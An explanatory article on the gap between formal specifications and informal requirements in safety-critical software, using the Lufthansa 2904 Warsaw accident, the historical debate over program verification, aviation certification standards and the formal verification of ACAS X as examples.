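# Formal specifications and informal requirements in safety-critical software and learned systems

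## What is the gap between a formal specification and an informal requirement?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It brakes aircraft, sets railway signals and controls doses of radiation. Engineers test such software heavily, but tests can show only that bugs are present, not that they are absent. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point at a NATO conference in 1969, and the book chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* repeats it. Because an untested input may still cause a failure, engineers also write a proof for some systems, a chain of logical steps from stated premises that covers every input.

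A *formal specification* describes, in a mathematical language, how a system must behave. It provides the exact statement that a proof needs. An *informal requirement* describes in ordinary language what people want from the system, and it concerns the world outside the computer (the aircraft should stop before the runway ends, two trains should never meet). In *Declarative specifications*, Fuchs and Robertson (1996) call getting from the requirement to the specification "extremely difficult", because whoever does it must first overcome a "conceptual gap" that begins at the application domain.

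A *specification gap* is any difference between what a formal specification states and what the informal requirement behind it means. Proving that a system meets its specification does not narrow this gap, because the proof takes the specification as given. Engineers therefore distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification and its assumptions about the world are right.

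That is the common usage, but not all standards follow it. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses "software validation" for confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification, which most programmers would call verification. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that this leaves engineers without a word for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover.

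### The relation between world and machine

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in software engineering, worked out an account of the problem in the 1990s which requirements engineers still use. Its main statement is their paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" of 1997. In the summary that Zave gives of it, where requirements are concerned the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The account comes down to one line:

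D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails": in every situation where D and S are both true, R is true as well.

The requirement, R, concerns the world and may mention things that no computer can sense. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a building that only authorized people may enter. A lock can detect what someone types on its keypad, but not whether that person is authorized.

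The specification, S, may mention only what the machine and the world share, namely the inputs the machine receives and the outputs it controls. An example is "When someone types a valid password, unlock the door."

D holds the *domain assumptions*, the claims about the world needed to infer R from S. In Easterbrook's example, one is that authorized people remember their passwords and do not share them. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same lock running the same correct program does not keep anyone out.

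R and D differ in grammatical mood. A requirement expresses a wish, which people can negotiate or weaken, while a domain assumption describes how the world behaves and is true or false whatever people agree to. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, distinguishes several kinds of statement in D: laws of nature, which always hold; hypotheses that people expect to hold in practice, such as that nobody uses a car's handbrake below −50°; and expectations about how people will behave, which the machine cannot enforce. The argument relies on all of them equally, so a false statement of any kind does it the same damage.

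Van Lamsweerde adds the condition that the statements on the left must be consistent with each other. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a specification that contradicts itself would "satisfy" any requirement. Such contradictions are a practical danger. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reports Jackson's warning that different specialists often write the requirements for different parts of a system, and that people often overlook that the parts can contradict each other.

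Formal symbols also need a tie to the things they stand for. Zave and Jackson call this tie a *designation*. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course sheet based on their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. The designation must be in ordinary language, because a logician cannot learn whether an aircraft with one wheel down is on the runway by manipulating the symbol OnRunway.

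### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed in a storm at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. Textbooks on requirements have used the accident ever since, often in a simplified form, so the details below come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

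An airliner slows down on the ground with three devices. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The third device is the wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are very dangerous in flight, and the A320's designers therefore made the aircraft's computers lock them until the sensors indicated a landing. In terms of the relation:

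- **R:** The crew can use the spoilers and reversers whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and at no other time.
- **S:** Once the crew selects them, the spoilers extend if both main shock absorbers carry a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both main landing gears turn faster than 72 knots. The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- **D:** Both shock absorbers carry that load whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and only then. The wheels turn faster than 72 knots only on the runway.

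The conditions in S come from the accident report. R is a reconstruction modeled on the requirement for reverse thrust that Easterbrook takes from Jackson, and D is what must be added to make the argument valid. If the aircraft is on the runway, both shock absorbers carry the load, so both devices are available. If either device is available, the load or wheel-speed condition is met, so the aircraft is on the runway. A computer could check that this argument is valid.

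D combines two assumptions. The first, that both legs are loaded only when the aircraft is on the runway, ensures that the devices stay locked in flight. The second, that both legs are loaded whenever the aircraft is on the runway, ensures that the crew can brake after landing. In the storm at Warsaw, the first assumption held but the second failed, because the aircraft was on the runway without load on both legs.

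The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and flew the approach about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. To counter the crosswind the pilot touched down with the aircraft banked about 3° to the right. The copy of the accident report that the University of Bielefeld (1996) published contains a second-by-second table of what followed, on a runway 2,800 m long:

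| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear on the ground | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear on the ground | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:52 | Crew sets reverser levers to full | 1,112 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear on the ground | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
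| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 15:34:19 | End of runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | Impact with embankment | 2,890 m | 58 knots |

For nine seconds the aircraft ran along the runway on its right wheels, and soon its nose wheel, while the computers kept the spoilers and reversers locked. The two shock absorbers needed a combined load of 12.6 tonnes to compress, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but at that speed the wings were still lifting too much of the weight for the left one to compress. The spoilers would have reduced this lift, but they couldn't open because of it. The aircraft covered 755 m in those nine seconds. The Warsaw commission estimated that it would have needed roughly another 310 m of runway to stop.

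Van Lamsweerde gives a different account of the false assumption. The accident, he writes, "might have resulted" from the belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway, which fails when the tyres ride up on a film of water (aquaplaning). Easterbrook's version of the example likewise has a specification that tests only for turning wheels. These versions are useful for teaching but explain only part of what happened. The real reverser logic had no wheel-speed test, so the unloaded left leg locked the reversers, and water could not have. Water is relevant to the spoilers' alternative condition, fast wheels on both sides, because a tyre that doesn't grip is slow to spin up. But the left gear was not yet firmly down, so the crew could not have relied on that condition being met even without the water. The water clearly did harm later, in the roll-out, when aquaplaning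 weakened the braking that the crew finally had.

The report gives two different accounts of the wheel brakes. The brakes do not depend on the 72-knot test in its description of the system, but in its narrative they start only once the wheels reach 72 knots, about four seconds after the left gear touches down. In both accounts, the brakes depend on the wheels turning on a wet runway. The pilot's first attempt to brake, just after the right gear touched down, had no effect.

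The aircraft did not malfunction. The commission found it serviceable, and the spoilers were fully extended two seconds after the left leg compressed, as S requires. The commission's statement of causes put the crew's decisions and actions first. They landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit (the flight recorder showed 18 knots at the start of the touchdown) when they could still have gone around. The aircraft's design features, which limited the use of the brakes, came second, together with thin guidance in the manual on landing distances.

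In Zave and Jackson's scheme, "the pilots erred" and "the assumption was false" are overlapping explanations. The assumption that crews will land within the limits is one of van Lamsweerde's expectations about people, and it belongs in D with the physics. It was also shaky. Under Lufthansa's manual, crews could add up to 20 knots in windshear if the runway was long enough, and were to hold that speed until the flare just before touchdown. Airbus's manual allowed 15, and in its comments on the accident Airbus warned against carrying the extra speed down to the runway.

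### Three ways to fail

Even if the program satisfies S exactly, and so has no bug in the ordinary sense, people can still fail to get what they wanted. The relation leaves three possible reasons for this. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) sort the failures of machine-learning systems in much the same way in *From Failure to Alignment*.

The specification can be wrong or missing. In this case R is what people want and D is true, but S permits behaviour that breaks R or doesn't cover the case at hand. An "or" in place of an "and" is enough to cause this. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* rewrites the crew manual's description of the A320 braking system as formal state diagrams and finds many such problems: strings of conditions without brackets to show their grouping, several terms for one quantity, and wording that doesn't make clear whether a condition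 refers to a lever's position or to the act of moving it. In the passage it reproduces, the spoilers extend "at MLG touch down", that is, when the main landing gear touches down. A pilot who had just felt the right-hand wheels hit the runway would expect spoilers on that description, but the computers relied on a sensor's reading on each leg. Ladkin's remedy is to give every such condition two names, one for the state of the world and one for its sensed value.

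A domain assumption can be false. In that case, R is what people want and S would deliver it in the world that D describes, but the actual world is different. Warsaw is an example. Van Lamsweerde describes a technique for finding such assumptions in advance, called obstacle analysis, in which engineers negate an assumption and ask what could make the negation true. The negation in this case is "the aircraft is on the runway and one leg is not carrying its load". A fast or banked touchdown could make that true, and gusty weather can cause both. This is easy to see with hindsight, but the method works only for people who already know how aircraft land in crosswinds. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, concludes that validating requirements depends heavily on such knowledge. Even experts cannot know that their list of obstacles is complete. It might omit,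 for example, a case Easterbrook imagines, in which mice stow away in the wheel bay and use the wheels for exercise in mid-flight.

The requirement itself can also be wrong. Even when D is true, S is right and R holds, people can discover that R was not what they wanted. The commission found that a crew could not override the lock even in an emergency, and it recommended that Airbus analyse whether to let crews use spoilers and reversers regardless of the logic. Anyone who favours such an override rejects the clause "and at no other time" in R. There is a serious case against the override, because it would let a frightened or mistaken crew deploy the devices in the air, which the lock was there to prevent. The disagreement is about which risk people would rather run, so neither a proof nor a measurement of the shock absorbers can settle it.

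The borders between the three depend on what people wrote down. If "on the runway" means "with both main gears firmly down", then D was true at Warsaw, because the aircraft was not yet on the runway. S and R both held, and the fault was in the requirement, under which the crew could not use the brakes when they badly needed them. Designations therefore matter, and it helps to record assumptions before an accident. The classification is still useful because the repairs differ. Engineers can correct a specification on their own authority. If an assumption is false, they must either change the design or restrict the conditions in which people may use it. If a requirement is wrong, they must go back to the people who asked for the system.

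In Easterbrook's account, verification means checking that the program meets S and that D and S entail R. Once everything is written down precisely, these are objective questions that a machine could in principle answer. Validation means checking that D is true and complete and that R is what people need, which remain matters of judgement on which competent engineers may disagree.

The question is more pressing for a learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Bennaceur and colleagues observe that, for such components, S is often underspecified and D includes assumptions about the training data and operating environment that are often implicit or only partly understood.

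## Can a proof show that a specification says what was meant?

A proof cannot show this, because it connects formal statements to each other, and what somebody meant is not a formal statement. A sorting program makes the problem easy to see. Suppose its specification is "the output list is in order". For an output y with n entries, that means:

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An empty list has no neighbouring entries, so no two are in the wrong order, and the proof takes one line. The usual repair is to require also that every value occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. The program then fails the specification for every input except an empty list.

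Proving that the repaired specification is right would require a formal statement of what "sorting" means, call it M, and a proof that the specification entails M. But M is also a string of symbols that somebody wrote to try to capture an idea, so it needs the same check, as would any further statement above it. However many such proofs are added, someone must still compare the topmost statement with what was meant, and no proof can make that comparison. There can still be evidence that the specification is right, and M may be much easier to judge than the specification below it.

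### The dispute over program verification

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) used this point against researchers who were then trying to prove programs correct. They quoted the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone would show that a precise definition of logical correctness is the same as his "vague intuitive feeling" for it. They argued that because software requirements are informal and programs are formal, the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal".

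Their main objection, however, was social. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result, whereas nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real system. Researchers have since proved the code of a whole operating-system kernel against its specification, so the prediction has held up poorly, but the logical point does not depend on it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when an editor was reprinting the paper as a classic, a colleague of the editor accused it of overreach.

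De Millo and colleagues added that a proof has value only if people derived the program and the specification independently. Suppose a sorting program drops repeated values, so an engineer cannot prove that its output is a rearrangement of its input. The engineer might weaken the specification to require only that the output contain the same values as the input, regardless of how often each occurs. The proof then succeeds, but only because the engineer changed the specification to match the program.

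Replies appeared that November in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The longest came from W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher who answered the paper quotation by quotation. He agreed with the critics about the informal step, and admitted that he and most of his field had long thought otherwise. Maurer wrote that engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to resemble a work-to-rule, in which staff follow every rule to the letter and the work suffers. His example was a program that sends a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had ruled it out.

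Another correspondent, Richard Hill, had worked on statistical software for ten years and could not recall a case where a correctness proof would have helped. In his experience, programming bugs were easy to fix once found, while errors in the specification often forced a rewrite. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Of that time, 40% went on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures are only weak evidence for his view, since users also request enhancements when their needs change.

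Joshua Turner argued that verifiers would become a historical curiosity because they could only show that one encoding of a specification matches another. He was right about this limit, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Two people who work separately and in different notations are less likely to make the same mistake, so agreement between their encodings is evidence that both are correct.

Six years later, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith generalized the argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that programmers first form a model of the world that leaves most of it out, and then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the specification and the program are compatible, but not that the model fits the world. Smith wanted to call this compatibility "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

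His small example resembles the sorting case. A specification requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves a program correct, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. They add that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. The example also corrects a claim in Hill's letter that testing cannot, by definition, detect an error in the specification. It cannot if the testers take their expected results from the specification, but here a person ran the program and saw that the answer was not what they wanted.

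Smith's large example involves a mistaken assumption about the world rather than a problem of wording. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The designers had relied on a false domain assumption, part of D in the relation D, S ⊨ R, about what could return such an echo. A proof that the software was correct would have taken the same assumption as a premise.

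The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) attacked verification in *Program Verification*. He argued that algorithms are logical structures and so suitable for deductive proof, but that programs are causal models of those structures. Programs run on physical machines, he reasoned, and people can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience. This gap between the program and the hardware is in addition to the one between the requirement and the specification.

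In *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1989), ten verification researchers answered that Fetzer had attacked a "straw man", because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that his target was the account of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. He had some grounds for this, since Hoare writes that deductive reasoning can in principle find, from a program's text, "all the consequences of executing" it (quoted in Barwise, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, 1989).

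Barwise, a logician, treated program verification as applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer, and he called confusing the model with the computer itself the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought models of computers were better than most models in science, because people build computers and know how they work. This answers Fetzer fairly well, but it does not help with specifications, because they depend on things nobody designed, such as the customer's intentions and the weather at Warsaw.

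Ladkin (2019) gives a shorter answer to Fetzer in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, a single inference proves that a given program satisfies it, so program verification is clearly possible. The example also has the widest possible specification gap, because every program satisfies TRUE. The specification that requires only order has a smaller gap of the same kind.

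### Checks short of proof

Suppose a hospital uses the sorting program on its waiting list. Each entry is a recorded arrival time, and staff are to see patients in order of arrival. All three kinds of failure are possible. The specification is wrong if it requires only that the output be sorted, because an empty list meets that condition. A domain assumption is false if the clocks at the hospital's two entrances show different times. The requirement is wrong if staff should see the most urgent patient first.

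Engineers can derive consequences from the specification and show them to people who know the work. If the specification requires only that the list be in order, an empty list is acceptable even when three patients are waiting, and any nurse will object. The full specification and the assumption about the clocks together imply that the patient at the top of the list arrived first. A porter who knows that one clock runs ten minutes slow can refute that, and a nurse might say that arrival time shouldn't determine the order. This technique can therefore catch all three kinds of failure, but only if someone derives a consequence that reveals the failure and shows it to a person who can recognize it.

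A consistency check needs less knowledge of hospitals. It tests whether the statements in a specification can all be true together, which for a sorting program means that every input has at least one permitted output. Suppose someone had written < in place of ≤. If two patients arrived at 9:05, the output would have to contain both entries, but the first would need an earlier arrival time than the second, which is impossible. A tool can find this mistake on its own. But it would pass the specification that requires only order, since the empty list always satisfies it. It would also miss the slow clock and the wrong requirement, unless somebody had written another statement that contradicts them.

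Animating a specification means running it in a tool that shows what it permits. Stock, Vu and colleagues (2021) explain in *IVOIRE* that some animators list every step possible from the current state, so the user need not think of inputs. Suppose the waiting list contains 9:20, 9:05 and 9:10, and the animator tries only outputs of up to three entries made from those times. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, it permits 20 different outputs, from the empty list to three copies of 9:20, whereas the full specification permits one. Anyone who sees the 20 will notice that something is missing, and a nurse who watches the correct list at work may realize that it is in the wrong order for her purposes. So animation can expose a wrong specification or a wrong requirement. It is poor at exposing false assumptions because, as Smith says of simulation in general, it runs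 inside the model, and in this model the clocks agree. The number of cases also grows very quickly with the number of possible values.

Two people can also write the specification independently. One might write "the output is in order", and the other "every entry in the input appears in the output as often as before, earliest first". A tool then looks for a case that one version permits and the other forbids, such as returning an empty list when the input is not empty. This doesn't show which version is right, but the engineers can then ask whether that case should be allowed.

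Easterbrook and Callahan (1997), in *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*, gave four people, two of them experts in the field, a requirement for the International Space Station and asked each to turn it into a table of conditions. The requirement was one long sentence of "ands" and "ors" about when to switch the devices on a data bus to their backups. All four tables differed, both in the number of conditions and in which combinations should trigger the switch. An automated consistency check later found that conditions meant to exclude each other did not, but the researchers judged that this added nothing because the tables had already exposed the bad wording. A study of four people and one sentence can't show how common such disagreements are. Comparing separately written versions catches errors in a specification and ambiguity in a requirement, but it misses any mistake that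 all the writers share.

When a specification is long, engineers can prove a short property of it that people find easier to judge. Researchers used security theorems in this way to check the specification of the seL4 operating-system kernel. If the sorting specification ran to several pages, "the output has as many entries as the input" would still fit on one line, and hospital staff could confirm that they want it. This property follows from the full specification, but not from the order requirement alone, because an empty output counts as ordered even when the input has entries.

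*A Case for Specification Validation* (Heimdahl, 2008) describes a large application of this technique to a flight guidance system, which computes pitch and roll commands for an aircraft. Engineers built a formal model of the system's mode logic, about 160 pages long, and translated the English requirements into more than 300 short properties. They then used a model checker, a tool that searches the states a model can reach for one that violates a property. One requirement, which everybody had considered settled, was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode if that mode is not already selected. This property failed because another event at the same moment could take priority, and because the system has two identical units and the inactive one ignores the switch.

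By the end, the engineers had modified almost all the English requirements. Not every change meant an aircraft had been in danger. In the heading example, the existing software already handled both cases correctly, and only the written requirement was wrong. A failed proof of this kind reveals a conflict between the specification and the stated requirement, and people must decide which to change. It can also force them to write down a domain assumption, but it cannot test whether the assumption is true.

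A proof can also succeed because of a mistake in the model. Many of the flight guidance properties had the form "if the pilot selected this mode by hand, then ...". If a mistake makes the first half always false, the proof succeeds whatever the second half is, so it gives no assurance about the system. In the same way, the empty list is in order because it has no entries to compare.

The programmers had relied on experience to handle the two exceptions to the heading rule, which were not in any specification. Heimdahl calls this "collateral validation" and warns that engineers lose it when they generate code automatically. A programmer who reads "the output list is in order" will write an ordinary sort. A code generator has no such experience and could produce the program that returns an empty list.

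### Validation obligations

The IVOIRE project tries to make such checks systematic. It starts from the proof obligation, a formula that a tool extracts from a formal model by fixed rules and that someone must prove. Stock and colleagues define a *validation obligation* as a check of whether one or more formal models comply with a particular requirement. Each obligation has a name, a task such as animation or model checking, the models it applies to and sometimes parameters. Its result is true or false. A requirement counts as validated once all the tasks attached to it succeed.

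For the waiting list, an engineer might write an obligation that replays a recorded example, in which the input 9:20, 9:05 and 9:05 gives the output 9:05, 9:05 and 9:20. This will succeed on the full specification, but also on the specification that requires only order, because that specification permits the correct output along with many wrong ones. Replaying an example shows that a specification allows a wanted behaviour, but doesn't show that it rules out unwanted ones. The engineer needs a second obligation, in which a model checker tests whether the output always has as many entries as the input. For this reason, Stock and colleagues accept model checking and proof as validation techniques, although most engineers class them as verification. Stock and colleagues exclude checks for problems such as integer overflow and infinite loops, which they regard as verification only.

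If an obligation fails, they suggest asking whether someone mistranslated the requirement into the task or the model, and whether the requirement conflicts with another. The first question can uncover a wrong specification, and the second a wrong requirement. A false assumption about the clocks will not make either of the two waiting-list obligations fail, because the tool runs them on the model, not in the hospital.

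Validation obligations are most useful when a model changes. Engineers often develop a formal model by *refinement*, in which they replace an abstract version with a more detailed one and prove that it preserves the abstract behaviour. Once a validation obligation has succeeded, they expect it to hold in every later refinement, so they check it again each time. In 2021, Stock and colleagues had not yet settled how this should work when engineers branch off a simplified version for a particular expert. A more basic limit is that a person has to think of each validation obligation, whereas tools can extract proof obligations automatically. An engineer who never wonders whether patients can vanish from the list will write only the replay, which will succeed even if they can.

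## How does aviation check its requirements?

Civil aviation spreads its checks over several standards instead of relying on individual engineers to think of every one. The division roughly follows the line between validation and verification. For the aircraft and its systems, developers use SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which covers both validating requirements and verifying that the design implements them. A companion standard, ARP4761A, describes methods for assessing safety. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes how requirements are passed down from the aircraft to its systems, then to individual items of hardware or software.

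For a software item, developers use DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. Its scope is narrower. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), slides on the drafting committee's work, the previous edition covered verification but not validation, and took the safety requirements as an input. A programmer may well notice and report a requirement that looks odd, but a team can meet every objective of DO-178C while building exactly what a mistaken requirement describes.

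### From a hazard to code

The thrust reversers in the Warsaw accident can show how a requirement passes through development. The example is simplified and assumes today's standards, so Airbus may not have developed the A320 this way in the 1980s.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what happens if each function of the aircraft fails or operates at the wrong time, and grade the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight could destroy the aircraft, so engineers grade that failure catastrophic and must show that it will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a design mistake in software, so the grade sets an assurance level instead, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to D for minor effects. The level determines how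 much evidence the developers must produce.

A reverser that stays locked after landing, as at Warsaw, is a separate entry in the assessment. It would probably get a lower grade, because the wheel brakes can usually stop the aircraft.

From the catastrophic entry, engineers write a system requirement that the reversers shall stay locked unless both main shock absorbers are compressed. They should validate this requirement at this stage, along with the assumption about the shock absorbers. The software team turns it into a high-level requirement ("command the unlocking of the reversers only if the crew has selected reverse and both sensors read compressed"), and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. One might state that a function returns "true" exactly when its three inputs are all true. Traceability links connect each requirement to the code that implements it, and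 each piece of code back to a requirement.

Suppose the sensors flicker when a wheel bounces. A software designer adds a rule that a leg counts as compressed only after its sensor has shown compression for half a second. This rule doesn't come from a system requirement, so it is a *derived requirement*, and under DO-178C the team must send it back to the people doing the safety assessment. Half a second is about 40 metres of runway at the speed the Warsaw aircraft was travelling when its left gear touched down. The rule looks routine to a programmer, and only someone who knows the landing distances can judge whether the delay is acceptable.

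Reviewers check each level of requirements against the one above. Testers derive tests from the requirements, run them on the compiled program, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the three-input function, four tests are enough: one with all three inputs true, and three with a single input false. One of these reproduces the conditions of the Warsaw landing, with reverse selected, the right leg compressed and the left leg not. The program returns the expected result, "locked", so the test passes.

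This system has a very good record of catching coding errors. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report no deaths attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous edition appeared in 1992. The system is also expensive, since projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Moy and Ledinot add that the errors that do appear in service tend to be in the requirements.

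### What a proof may replace

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods in place of many reviews and some tests. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, described the draft in 2010. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Developers must also describe and justify every assumption in the analysis.

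Measuring how much code the tests have exercised makes no sense for a proof, which covers all inputs anyway. DO-333 therefore replaces that measurement with four other activities, which Moy and Ledinot set out:

| What developers must show | What a tool can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| They have fully verified each requirement | Prove it for every input | Justify assumptions, such as the range of a sensor |
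| The set of requirements is complete | Check that the cases cover all inputs and do not overlap | Look for requirements that nobody wrote |
| Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Compare the data flow in the code with the design | Decide which dependencies they intend |
| No code lacks a requirement | Give some confidence through the other three checks | Review the code for parts that can never run |

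Brown and colleagues also address the specification gap directly. They write that if engineers translate an informal requirement into a formal one, a review or analysis should show that the formal requirement is a "conservative representation" of the original, meaning that software that satisfies the formal requirement also satisfies the informal one. They warn that this may be hard to establish when the two differ greatly. A human must also review any derived requirement, because formal methods cannot show that it has a good reason to exist.

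Developers usually prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output, so they must also show that compilation preserves those properties. They must always still do some testing on the real hardware.

Airbus began moving formal verification tools from research into its software teams in 2001. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) describes the results. The main replacement for testing was *unit proof*. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of a C function as logical formulas, a programmer writes the function, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the function satisfies the formulas. Airbus used unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A380, the A400M and the A350. According to Moy and Ledinot, it took less effort overall than unit testing, chiefly because engineers can easily rerun the proofs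 after a change.

Other tools handled entire programs, but only for properties that any program should have, not for requirements about runways or reversers. One computed an upper bound on how long a task can run, and another a bound on the memory it needs. A third, Astrée, which Airbus was still evaluating in 2009, could analyse 500,000 lines of code for errors such as division by zero. It raised almost no false alarms on the kind of program its makers had specialised it for. In similar trials on its Falcon business jets, Dassault Aviation used tools to prove a few hundred assertions, mostly that a number stays within a range, on flight control code of roughly 50,000 lines.

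Airbus could prove small pieces of code against specific requirements and large programs against generic ones, but not large programs against their specific requirements. Souyris and colleagues wrote that no cost-effective industrial technique existed for this, and Airbus kept its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tested against them. Airbus was a pioneer in formal verification. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software*, by Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, describes verification in the industry as still mostly simulation and testing. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal methods tools had rarely gone through the qualification that certification generally calls for. Most certified avionics has no end-to-end proof, and its safety case depends on process, review and testing.

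### Requirements in restricted English

High-level requirements stay informal partly because few aerospace engineers write temporal logic, the branch of logic with symbols for time. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, tries to remove that obstacle. The engineer fills fixed slots in an English sentence (a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response), and the tool produces the formula. A requirement for the reversers could read:

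> When selected & left_compressed & right_compressed the reverser_control shall within 1 second satisfy unlocked

Let p stand for the whole condition and q for "unlocked". Apart from details about how a run begins and ends, the formula is:

(p → F≤1 q) ∧ G((¬p ∧ X p) → X F≤1 q)

G means "at every moment", X "at the next moment" and F≤1 "at some moment within one second". The first half covers the case where p is true from the start, and the second covers every later moment when p changes from false to true.

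"When" now has an exact meaning, the moment the condition *becomes* true. Ladkin complained that the A320 manual left this kind of detail unclear. But the software would still satisfy the formula if the reversers unlocked half a second after touchdown and locked again immediately, with the aircraft still rolling at 150 knots. Nobody who read the English sentence would have accepted that. FRET shows the meaning of each requirement in words and diagrams and lets the engineer simulate it, so there is a fair chance of spotting the gap before anyone writes code. FRET cannot help determine whether left_compressed is true of every aircraft on a runway.

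### ACAS X

Mid-air collision avoidance is a good subject for proof because people agree on the goal. Large airliners already carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, whose advice comes from an enormous table with a score for each possible advisory in each situation. To produce the table, the designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and had a computer search for the advice that makes a collision least likely while disturbing pilots as little as possible. Because the computer generated the scores, there is no rule behind each one for a reviewer to read.

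Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to check a version of the table known as run 13. They used the standard definition of a near mid-air collision, two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The system cannot always prevent this, because two aircraft may already be too close when the encounter begins. The researchers therefore worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, which is the set of situations in which following the advisory is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision.

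Suppose the advisory is to climb. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), rᵥ the closing speed, and h the intruder's height above one's own aircraft. Let hₜ be the height gained relative to the intruder after t seconds by a pilot who does the least that the advisory demands. The situation is safe if, for every t ≥ 0,

|r − rᵥt| > 500 feet, or hₜ − h > 100 feet.

At each moment, the aircraft must be far enough apart horizontally, or the climbing one must be far enough above the other. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing head-on at 1,000 feet per second when one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If its pilot responds at once, accelerating upwards at a quarter of g, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe from a distance of roughly 6,050 feet. If the designers instead assume that the pilot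 takes three seconds to react, and that the aircraft may accelerate downwards at up to a third of g during that time, the same advisory needs about 17,600 feet in the worst case, nearly three times as far.

The proof uses a *hybrid model*, which combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with discrete events such as a new advisory. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, the researchers proved that no near-collision ever occurs if the system issues each advisory only inside its safe region and both aircraft behave as the model assumes. The theorem does not refer to the table, so it also holds for any later version of the table.

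They then compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Assuming a three-second reaction, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3%, where the table's choice was not provably safe but a different one would have been. With an immediate reaction, the figure was 2.4%. The other 97.7% includes both points where the table's choice was provably safe and points where no advisory would have helped.

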